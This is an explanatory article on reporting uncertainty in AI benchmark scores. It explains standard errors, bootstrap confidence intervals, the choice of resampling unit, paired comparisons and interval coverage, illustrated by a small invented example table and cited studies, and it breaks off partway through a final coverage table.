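# Bootstrap confidence intervals and repeated runs in AI benchmark reporting, and what publishing only averages hides

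## What a benchmark score measures and what an error bar says

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the results. Developers use benchmarks to measure progress, and researchers, buyers and governments use the scores to compare models. The score is usually an average, such as 63.5% of tasks solved, and like any average over a limited sample, it is uncertain. A different set of similar questions would have given a somewhat different score, and so would a second run on the same questions. Evaluators can show this uncertainty by running the benchmark several times and reporting the spread of scores. They can also put a confidence interval around the average, often using the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. Many evaluators do neither and publish only the average.

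### From one task to one score

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software repairs from real GitHub projects. Each repair is an item, the term for one question or task in a benchmark. One item is to make a small addition to Django, a Python web framework, so that a program can loop directly over the pages of a long listing. The model works on it inside a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control loop that turn a model into an agent. Here the scaffold lets the model type commands and read the results. One try at one item is an attempt. When the agent stops, a grader marks the attempt 1 or 0. The grader for this benchmark is a set of automated tests. A run is one complete pass through the 500 items, with one attempt at each, and its score is the share of attempts marked 1. Evaluators with several runs average the run scores, and that average is the aggregate result.

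Each attempt also produces a run log, the full record of the agent's input, its words and actions, and the grader's verdict. Terms differ between organisations. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task", an attempt a "trial" and a run log a "transcript".

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two attempts at the Django item by one agent, built on the open model Qwen3-32B. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how freely the software chooses among them, and at zero it always takes the most probable. Both attempts ran at temperature zero, so they should have been identical, but they matched only for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first attempt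 then searched a single file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and passed the tests.

Table A is an invented benchmark, small enough to check by hand, with ten items and four runs.

**Table A**

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
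| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| 8 to 10 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Score | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 24 of 40 = 60% |

The aggregate result is 60%. A developer who ran the benchmark only once could have published 50% or 70% in good faith.

### Where chance enters

Chance comes in first with the choice of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of similar questions, and splits the score on item *i* into two parts:

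$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's average score on item $i$ over infinitely many attempts, and $\epsilon_i$ is the chance difference between that average and the score on the attempt it made. For item 6 in Table A, $x_i$ is about one half, judging from four attempts, so $\epsilon_i$ is about plus or minus one half. Which $x_i$ enter the benchmark score depends on which items were drawn. If two items like 8 to 10 had replaced two like 1 to 5, the same model would have scored 40%.

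Random sampling of answers contributes to $\epsilon_i$. Above temperature zero, the software picks each token partly at random, and each of the thousands of picks in a long answer changes the odds for all later ones. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to avoid this variation, because doing so in effect changes the model and may just move the variation elsewhere. In Miller's example, a model answers true/false questions with chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between items triples.

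Temperature zero does not entirely remove the randomness either, as the Django attempts show, because the serving hardware rounds its sums. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch size, which is the number of requests the system handles together. The difference is usually harmless, but it can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one answer, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another answer to the same question. They ran four small open models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had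 a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, its standard deviation was 1.04 points. Computing in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision nearly eliminated the variation on both sets.

Outside evaluators who rent a model over the internet cannot fix the batch size, because it depends on how many requests other customers are sending at that moment. In a 2025 analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason identical requests get different answers. The effect can be small, though. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports a test of a small Llama model on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with thousands of items. Batch size, precision and processor type each changed accuracy less than the date in the prompt did, and even the date's effect had a standard deviation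 of only 0.78% of the average score. Hardware effects are most worth suspecting when a benchmark is short or the model produces long chains of reasoning.

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works in, which can run short of memory or time. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic engineers describe running the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits, and the score was 6 points higher with no limits. Part of that difference is not noise, because generous memory lets an agent install large software packages and solve tasks in ways that tight limits prevent. The engineers also noticed that pass rates drifted with the time of day, which they attributed to network traffic but did not measure. The maintainers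 of Terminal-Bench have since calibrated the limits by the same method. In version 4.0, every task allows eight hours, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time.

Finally, the grader can make scores vary. Automated tests mostly return the same verdict on the same work, but an AI model acting as grader may not. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a small Gemini model marked the same computer-science exams five times. At temperature zero its marks never changed, but at 0.7 they varied with a standard deviation of more than one point in 31.8% of cases. Temperature zero does not guarantee identical verdicts from a grader either. *MARO* (2026), a paper on question answering over Korean policy reports, cites work by Tamba in which an AI judge's verdicts changed between repeated calls at that setting.

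### Standard error, confidence interval, coverage

The standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would show if evaluators repeated the measurement many times. They rarely can, so they estimate it from the spread within the data they have. For *n* independent items with average score $\bar{s}$, Miller gives

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

where $s_i$ is an item's average if the model attempted it more than once. In Table A the item averages are five 1s, two 0.5s and three 0s. Their squared distances from 0.6 add up to 1.90; dividing by 9 and by 10 and taking the root gives 0.145, or 14.5 percentage points.

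A confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure designed to capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The idea comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* describes his method in three steps: collect the data, compute a lower and an upper number by a fixed rule, and state that the true value lies between them. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which that statement is correct, and it can be lower than the stated level. The 95% describes the procedure over many uses, not the probability that the true value lies inside a particular interval. People very often misread it that way. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this and related misreadings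 in every group, including people with substantial statistical training.

With many items, the average roughly follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, in which about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the centre and 95% within 1.96. The usual 95% interval is therefore the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and a bar of plus or minus one standard error is about half as long. For Table A, the one-standard-error bar runs from 45.5% to 74.5% and the 95% interval from 31.5% to 88.5%. Small samples give a poor estimate of the spread, which lowers the confidence level of a one-standard-error bar. Motulsky (2014), in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, notes that with three values this bar is only a 58% interval. For ten items, the textbook correction replaces 1.96 with 2.26, which widens Table A's 95% interval to between 27% and 93%.

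The choice of bar matters most when readers compare two models by eye. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, argues that people treat bars that don't overlap as near-certain proof of a difference. Suppose two models are tested on separate sets of items, their scores have equal standard errors, and their one-standard-error bars just touch. The scores then differ by two standard errors, but the standard error of the gap is 1.41 times that of either score, so the gap is only 1.41 of its own standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If 95% intervals just touch, the figure is about 0.6%, as Arawjo points out, so checking whether they overlap is a cautious test. Readers can't tell which kind of bar they are looking at unless it is labelled.

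### Two questions, two intervals

The interval for Table A spans about 30% to 90%, yet the four runs scored between 50% and 70%. Both ranges are legitimate because a model's "accuracy" can mean two things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), defines benchmark accuracy as performance on exactly the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the potential items similar to them.

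Benchmark accuracy concerns only these ten items, so the only uncertainty comes from chance variation between attempts. The four run scores in Table A have a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Dividing by the square root of four gives a standard error of 4.1 points for their average and a 95% interval of about 52% to 68%, which is approximate because there are only four runs. For generalized accuracy, the items stand in for a larger population, and another draw might have been harder or easier. The standard error of 14.5 points reflects that uncertainty. Treating the 40 attempts as 40 separate items would give 7.7 points, which is not the right standard error for either kind of accuracy.

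The average is 60% in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which claim the evaluator is making. NIST's summary, *New Report*, says that simply dividing the spread of item scores by the square root of the number of items gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. In its comparison of 22 models, NIST observes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

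Real benchmarks show the same gap at a smaller scale. Bjarnason and colleagues ran an agent built on the model Devstral-2 ten times through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between single runs. Miller's formula puts the standard error of one such run, as a measure of generalized accuracy, at about 2.2 points. Averaging over more runs shrinks the effect of run-to-run variation towards zero, but it can't bring the standard error below about 1.9 points, because the rest comes from testing on only these 500 tasks. How much repetition helps depends on how the model's successes are distributed. In Miller's example, where item difficulty is spread evenly, making four attempts per item instead of one halves the variance, and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds of it.

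*A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), from Miller's employer, Anthropic, treats generalized accuracy, the average over all possible questions, as the real object of interest. NIST lets evaluators choose between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, provided they state which they are reporting. Generalized accuracy is more useful to most readers, because they want a model for new problems rather than for 500 repairs that programmers finished years ago. But it relies on an assumed wider population of questions, since benchmark makers seldom draw their items at random from an actual one. Benchmark accuracy doesn't need that assumption, and it suits a developer checking whether an update has broken something.

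Neither interval covers an error that stays the same in every run. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents. Rerunning the faulty version a hundred times would have produced a very narrow interval around the wrong score. A fixed memory limit or prompt wording also affects every run in the same way, so the interval leaves out its effect. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), current practice at best reports the variation from repeated sampling at identical settings, and leaves out sensitivity to the prompt.

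### Four levels of publication

How much of this a reader can check depends on what the evaluator releases. There are four levels, each including the ones before it:

1. The aggregate result, with or without an error bar. For Table A this is "60%".
2. Item-level scores: the mark of every attempt at every item, which can be a bare grid of ones and zeros with no text.
3. The items with answers: the wording of each question or task, the reference answer, and the answer the model gave.
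4. Full run logs.

The second level already tells the reader much more than the first. Suppose another model passes four of the ten items in three of four attempts and the other six in two of four. It also has 24 passes in 40 attempts and an average of 60%, but no item passes or fails every time, and its standard error for generalized accuracy is 4.1 points, compared with 14.5 for the model in Table A. A reader can work out either interval for either model from the grid. With the items and answers, the reader can also find out whether items 8 to 10 are hard or their answer key is wrong. The logs show how each attempt went. Bjarnason and colleagues learned from them that the failed Django attempt had found the right file and then put the new code in the wrong place.

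## How bootstrap confidence intervals are computed

Evaluators who have item-level scores can compute a confidence interval with a formula or with the bootstrap. A formula like Miller's works for averages and a few other quantities. The bootstrap uses a computer simulation instead, and the procedure is nearly the same for an average, a ratio or a rank.

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979). An analyst estimating a standard error usually has only one sample, so Efron let that sample stand in for the population and drew new samples from it. The paper's simplest example is a list of zeros and ones with average $\bar{x}$, the same form as benchmark answers marked wrong or right. This case needs no simulation, because algebra gives the variance of the resampled average as $\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})/n$, the textbook formula. The bootstrap is more useful for medians, where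 the jackknife, an older method that leaves out one observation at a time, fails. In 200 simulated samples of 13 observations each, the bootstrap estimate of the median's typical error averaged 1.01, against a true value of 0.95.

### The percentile bootstrap

For a benchmark with *n* items, each with a score averaged over its attempts, the simplest version has four steps:

1. Draw *n* items at random from the benchmark's own *n* items, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items will come up several times and others not at all.
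2. Compute the benchmark score on this resample exactly as on the real data.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 *B* times, usually 1,000 to 10,000, and keep all the scores.
4. Sort them. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval, and the standard deviation of the *B* scores is the bootstrap standard error.

One resample of Table A might contain item 2 twice, items 1 and 3 to 9 once each, and item 10 not at all, which gives a score of 70%. Over all possible resamples, the scores have a standard deviation of 13.8 points. The percentile interval runs from 30% to 85%, compared with 31.5% to 88.5% from Miller's formula. It extends further below the 60% average than above it because a failed item's score is further from the average than a passed item's. A percentile interval also can't extend below 0% or above 100%, whereas a formula interval sometimes does.

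A larger *B* reduces the noise of the simulation but adds no data. Every resample is drawn from the same ten items, so the resampled scores centre on 60% whatever the model's true accuracy is. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, responds to the suspicion that the method creates data out of nothing by explaining that analysts use the resamples only to judge how accurate the original estimate is. In Table A, 2.52% of all possible resamples score 30% or less, which is just above the 2.5% cut-off, so with 10,000 resamples the lower end of the interval is almost equally likely to come out at 30% or 35%. Millions of resamples would put it at 30%, but the interval would still be 55 points wide, and only more items could narrow it. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use. About 15,000 give a 95% chance that the share of the distribution beyond an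 endpoint is within a tenth of the intended 2.5%, or between 2.25% and 2.75%.

The method also can't show variation that the sample lacks. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots misuse what they remember about their users. Three models failed on all 200 items about deferring to a user's stored beliefs. The published 95% bootstrap interval for each model's failure rate runs from 100.0% to 100.0%, because any resample of 200 failures is another 200 failures. A model could still have passed a 201st item, and the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, would run from 98.1% to 100%.

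Bootstrap standard errors are slightly too small even in ordinary cases. Hesterberg shows that for an average, they equal the formula's standard error multiplied by $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, because resampling in effect divides the squared distances from the mean by *n*, while the formula divides by *n* − 1. That is why Table A gives 13.8 points instead of 14.5. The difference is negligible with 500 items but matters when there are very few things to resample. Hesterberg describes a British welfare survey with two people in each stratum, where the bootstrap would have made the standard error 29% too small. AI evaluators face the same problem when they resample a small number of runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) calls the shortfall severe at two or three runs, where the bootstrap misses a half or a third of the variance between runs,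 respectively.

### The BCa interval

The percentile method always reads off the same two percentiles. It works well if the resampled estimates centre on the original one and if the standard error would be the same for any true value. Efron's bias-corrected and accelerated interval (BCa), from 1987, relaxes both conditions by choosing different percentiles. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, give the percentile to use at each end as

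$$\alpha' = \Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 + z_\alpha}{1 - a\,(z_0 + z_\alpha)}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a share of the normal distribution, and $z_\alpha$ is −1.96 for the lower end of a 95% interval and +1.96 for the upper. The bias correction $z_0$ depends on the share of resampled estimates that fall below the original and is zero if exactly half do. The acceleration $a$ measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes. If both are zero, the formula returns 2.5% and 97.5%, so the BCa interval is the same as the percentile interval.

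DiCiccio and Efron's worked example uses immune-cell counts from 20 HIV patients and estimates a measure of the counts' spread as 1.68. Of 2,000 simulated samples, 1,179 gave a lower value, so $z_0$ was 0.226. The value of $a$ was 0.105. With these values, the 90% BCa interval used the 15.7th and 99.5th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th. It ran from 1.10 to 3.18, while the usual symmetric interval ran from 0.80 to 2.55.

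In theory, the coverage error of each BCa endpoint shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the symmetric interval. Some evaluation software now offers BCa alongside the percentile method, including the Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) and the large-scale framework *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026), which recommends BCa especially for skewed data. BCa is less useful for benchmarks than the theory suggests, because both corrections are usually close to zero for an average over hundreds of items. On small sets of pass/fail scores, simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found lower coverage for BCa than for the plain bootstrap.

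### From machine translation to reinforcement learning

The bootstrap became familiar in AI evaluation through machine translation. The field's main metric, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences a system's output shares with human translations. It pools the counts over the whole test set, so a BLEU score isn't an average of sentence scores, and the ordinary standard-error formula doesn't apply. In 2004 Philipp Koehn proposed drawing sentences from the test set with replacement to make many new test sets, and computing BLEU on each. To compare two systems, Koehn scored both on the same redrawn sentences and counted how often each one scored higher.

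In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, researchers often trained each algorithm only a few times on each of several dozen video games, then compared algorithms by their average scores. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues argued in 2021 that many such comparisons were unreliable, and recommended bootstrap intervals. Their version keeps the list of games fixed and resamples the training runs within each game. They paired it with the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores before averaging. In 2024, Miller described bootstrapping as a common way to get the standard error of a language model's benchmark score, citing OpenAI's evaluation software.

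Koehn resampled sentences, so his intervals describe how a system would do on other sentences. Agarwal and colleagues resampled runs, so their intervals describe how an algorithm would do if retrained on the same games.

### The resampled unit decides what the interval means

Hesterberg's general rule is to resample in the same way as the data arose. For a benchmark, the evaluator has to decide whether a repetition would change the items, the attempts or both. Table A shows how much this choice matters. The calculations below rely only on the fact that the average of *n* independent draws has 1/*n* of the variance of a single draw.

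**Resampling items.** The squared distances of the ten item averages from 0.6 add up to 1.90. One randomly drawn item therefore has a variance of 1.90/10 = 0.19, and the average of ten draws has a variance of 0.19/10 = 0.019. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.138, or 13.8 points. It is the standard error for generalized accuracy, because new items replace the old ones.

**Resampling attempts within items.** The evaluator keeps the ten items fixed and redraws each item's four attempts from its own four. The averages of items that always passed or always failed can't change. For items 6 and 7, each redrawn attempt passes with probability one half, so it has a variance of 0.25, and the average of four has a variance of 0.0625. The benchmark score is the sum of the ten item averages divided by ten, so its variance is (0.0625 + 0.0625)/100 = 0.00125, and the standard error for benchmark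 accuracy is 3.5 points. This is smaller than the 4.1 points calculated earlier from the four run scores because the narrowness factor applies again, here $\sqrt{3/4}$.

The two-level bootstrap first draws ten items, then redraws four attempts within each item drawn. The first step contributes 0.019 to the variance, as before. In the second step, the mean of the four redrawn attempts has a variance of 0.0625 for two of the ten items and zero for the rest. That averages 0.0125 per item drawn, which adds 0.00125 to the variance of the mean over ten draws. The total variance is 0.02025, so the standard error is 14.2 percentage points.

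**Resampling all 40 attempts as if they were independent** gives a standard error of 7.7 points, which fits neither kind of accuracy. The pool has 24 passes and 16 failures, so a single draw has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Dividing by 40 gives 0.006, and the square root is about 0.077. This is too small for generalized accuracy because four passes on item 1 are hardly more evidence about new items than one pass is. It is too large for benchmark accuracy because it counts the lasting difference between easy and hard items as random variation.

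Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern on real data in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6%, almost the same score as in Table A. They calculated GPT-4.1's within-item and pooled intervals by formula and its other two by bootstrap.

| What varies | Table A: standard error (points) | GPT-4.1: width of 95% interval (points) | What the result describes |
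|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 13.8 | 17.8 | Generalized accuracy |
| Attempts within items | 3.5 | 4.1 | Benchmark accuracy |
| Items, then attempts | 14.2 | 18.2 | Generalized accuracy, slightly too wide in principle |
| All attempts, pooled | 7.7 | 8.6 | Neither |

The third row is slightly too wide because item averages already contain run noise. Item 6 passed two of its four attempts, but another four might have given one or three. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the items' true success rates, $\mu_w$ the average variance of a single attempt around its item's true rate, and *R* the number of attempts per item, then the variance that an evaluator observes between item averages is on average

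$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}$$

Resampling items reproduces this whole sum, including the noise. Zhou and colleagues calculate that redrawing attempts then adds about $(R-1)/R$ of the noise term a second time. In Table A, the variance between item averages is 0.211, of which about 0.017 is run noise. Redrawing attempts adds another 0.0125, or three quarters of that noise.

The second level of resampling adds little width when most items always pass or always fail. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, it widened the interval by 0.3% to 4.8%. They use it anyway because the extra width roughly cancels the narrowness of the percentile method, as in Table A, where the two-level result of 14.2 is closer to the formula's 14.5 than the item-only result of 13.8. But the two errors are unrelated and won't cancel in general, so resampling whole items is the cleaner choice for generalized accuracy.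 With a single attempt per item, the second level changes nothing, because it always redraws the same attempt. The names of the two schemes vary between papers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls the item-only version the clustered bootstrap and the two-level version the hierarchical bootstrap, and describes the latter as more conservative.

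The order in which runs and tasks are resampled can matter much more than the double counting. *GraSP* (2026), a paper on AI agents, resamples its three runs and then draws tasks within each drawn run. If each drawn run gets its own set of tasks, as the wording suggests, lucky and unlucky draws of tasks partly average out across runs, as though each run had used a different benchmark. On Table A, this gives a standard error of 8.4 points, not far above the wrong pooled figure. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* instead draws one set of items per resample and uses it for all the drawn runs, which gives 14.6 points on Table A. The effect on the results in *GraSP* depends on how consistently its two methods differ from task to task.

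The description "95% bootstrap interval" is therefore incomplete unless it names the resampled unit. For Table A, the standard error could be 3.5 points or 14, depending on that unit. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) is a good model because it lists the unit for each of its metrics.

### Related items and Miller's formulas

Test items aren't always independent of each other. A reading test may include a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will miss several of them. To account for this, the bootstrap can resample whole passages, keeping all their questions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) explains that resampling the correlated scores one by one would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

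The benchmark of research ideas in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) had 1,200 comparisons between proposals, in 200 groups of six. The six comparisons in a group shared the same background literature and the same four proposals. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the models' intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the models' ranking.

Miller handles such groups, or clusters, with a formula instead. It starts from the ordinary standard error given earlier, which Miller names after the central limit theorem. For pass/fail scores it is approximately $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. Miller then adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

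$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} (s_i-\bar{s})(s_j-\bar{s})$$

The sum runs over all pairs of items *i* and *j* from the same cluster, with each pair counted once. If two items in a cluster both score above the average, or both below it, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and increases the standard error. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If scores within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

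Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, it rose by only 10%. The size of the correction evidently depends on the benchmark, and a reader can't calculate it from the average and the number of questions.

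Repeated attempts at the same item also form a cluster. For the 40 attempts in Table A, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 7.8 points. The clustered formula, which treats the four attempts at each item as a cluster, gives 13.8 points, the same as resampling items. Averaging the attempts within each item first, as in the earlier calculation, makes the clustered formula unnecessary here.

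Given these formulas, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an average unless the sampling scheme is complicated. That seems right for benchmarks with many items. Simulating 10,000 resamples of an average gives a slightly low, slightly noisy estimate of a number that the formula gives exactly. The formula also doesn't depend on a random seed, and a reader can check it by hand. Both methods are equally wrong when applied to 40 pooled attempts, because the evaluator has chosen the wrong unit.

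### Where the bootstrap is worth using

The bootstrap is most useful for quantities that have no simple formula, or only a poor one, such as ratios. In a study Hesterberg uses, 55 of 3,338 people with high blood pressure and 21 of 2,676 with low blood pressure had cardiovascular disease, a risk ratio of 2.10. The usual symmetric interval runs from 0.89 to 3.31, so it doesn't rule out equal risk. The same method applied to the logarithm of the ratio excludes a ratio of 1, so an analyst could pick the scale that gives the preferred answer. The bootstrap percentile interval is 1.31 to 3.70 on either scale, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the resampled ratios. AI evaluators report similar ratios, such as cost per solved task or one model's error rate relative to another's.

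The bootstrap can also give an interval for a median, but in a small sample the resampled median can take only a few values. Hesterberg advises caution with any statistic that depends on a handful of observations. The bootstrap fails altogether for the maximum. If a developer reports the best score from several runs, that score is a maximum, so resampling those runs won't give it a valid interval.

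When a result comes from a fitted curve or model, the evaluator repeats the entire fit on each resample. METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, resamples task families, tasks and attempts, then refits its curve of success against task length. *What Proves You Wrong* uses 10,000 resamples to refit a Bradley–Terry ranking, which turns wins and losses between pairs into one ability score per competitor.

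Confidence intervals for ranks are computed in a similar way. In each resample, Zhou and colleagues drew one set of problems and ranked all 16 models on it. They then took the middle 95% of each model's ranks, which covered two to four positions for every model but one. These ranges can't be computed from the models' separate standard errors, because the ranks depend on how all 16 models do on the same problems.

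### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models have attempted the same items, part of the luck is common to both. A draw with many hard items lowers both scores and may leave the gap between them unchanged. The paired bootstrap keeps the two models' scores on each item together:

1. For each item, average model A's attempts, average model B's attempts, and subtract to get the difference $d_i$.
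2. Draw *n* items with replacement, taking each item's difference along with it.
3. Average the drawn differences.
4. Repeat *B* times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval for the gap.

If the interval excludes zero, the gap is larger than the choice of items and random variation between attempts would easily explain. To get a *p*-value, *GraSP* shifts the resampled differences to centre on zero, then counts how often one is at least as large, in either direction, as the observed gap. If the items come in clusters, the evaluator draws clusters in step 2. In a two-level version, the evaluator uses the same draw of items for both models but redraws each model's attempts separately, because model A's first attempt at an item is unrelated to model B's.

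For a plain difference between averages, Miller again has a formula that does the same job:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (d_i-\bar{d})^2}$$

Compared with treating the two scores as independent, pairing lowers the variance of the gap by twice the covariance between the models' item scores, divided by *n*. The reduction is therefore largest when the models tend to fail the same items. If their successes are unrelated, pairing leaves the variance unchanged.

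The paired methods need both models' scores on each question. Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' results on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, taken from Meta's report on the Llama 3 models. Only the average accuracies were public, so Chandrahas had to invent a list of ones and zeros to match each average and compare the lists as if the models had answered different questions. After a correction for the 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not statistically significant, including GPT-4o's 0.8-point deficit to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chandrahas expects that a paired test would leave fewer gaps unresolved.

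## Simulation tests of whether the intervals are wide enough

A formula or a bootstrap returns a 95% interval for any list of scores, however short, but researchers can't check on a real benchmark whether such intervals contain the model's true accuracy 95% of the time, because they don't know the true accuracy. They can check this in a simulation, where they choose the true accuracy themselves. They generate results on many artificial benchmarks for a model with, say, 90% accuracy, compute an interval from each, and measure the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain 90%.

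Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran this test for several common kinds of evaluation. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook interval (the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) when there are many items. For the simplest case, they drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 pass/fail items), making 80,000 artificial benchmarks in total. Repeating the simulation with new random seeds changed the coverage by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

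With 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. The percentile bootstrap, with 10,000 resamples, also fell short, and both methods did worse on smaller benchmarks. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval stayed close to 95% at all four benchmark sizes.

### When a model gets everything right

Much of the shortfall comes from perfect or nearly perfect scores. If a model answers all 20 items of a benchmark correctly, the scores have no spread, so the standard error is zero and the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%. The small-sample correction doesn't help, because it only multiplies that zero by a larger number. The bootstrap interval also has zero width, as it did for the PersistBench models that failed all 200 items. Bowyer and colleagues found more zero-width intervals in real results,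 including bootstrap intervals for the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids this by computing the standard error differently. The textbook method uses the observed score $\hat\theta$. Wilson's method tries every possible true accuracy $\theta$, computes the standard error that this $\theta$ would imply, and keeps the values that satisfy

$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

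For a perfect score on $n$ items, the lowest accuracy that passes is $n/(n+1.96^2)$. With 20 items this is 20/23.84, so the interval runs from 83.9% to 100%. With 100 items it runs from 96.3% to 100%.

The Bayesian method starts from a prior, which states how plausible each accuracy is before the test. Bowyer and colleagues treat all accuracies from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After $S$ passes and $F$ failures, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+F$, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%. It excludes 100% only because it cuts 2.5% of the probability off each end. Taking the most plausible 95% instead gives 86.7% to 100%. Unlike a confidence interval, a Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, provided the reader accepts the prior.

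The Bayesian method had an advantage in the main simulation because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution it uses as its prior, which guarantees average coverage of exactly 95%. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried true accuracies clustered around the middle or near one end. The Bayesian intervals then tended to be too wide on small benchmarks, but this excess width shrank quickly as items were added. The Wilson interval's good coverage is more informative because that method needs no prior.

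The Clopper–Pearson interval is an exact method whose coverage never falls below the stated 95%. For 20 correct answers out of 20, its lower bound is 83.2%, the accuracy at which a perfect score would have a 2.5% chance. Bowyer and colleagues and the evalstats study below both favor the Wilson interval because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary.

### How many items are enough

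For pass/fail items with one attempt each, coverage can also be worked out without simulation. A model with 90% accuracy gets all 20 items right 12.2% of the time, and the textbook interval misses the truth each time. It also misses when the model gets 13 or fewer right, which is rare. Together these leave a coverage of 87.6%. The same calculation for other cases gives these figures:

**Coverage of 95% intervals: textbook / Wilson**

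| Items | True accuracy 50% | True accuracy 90% | True accuracy 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% / 96% | 88% / 96% | 33% / 94% |
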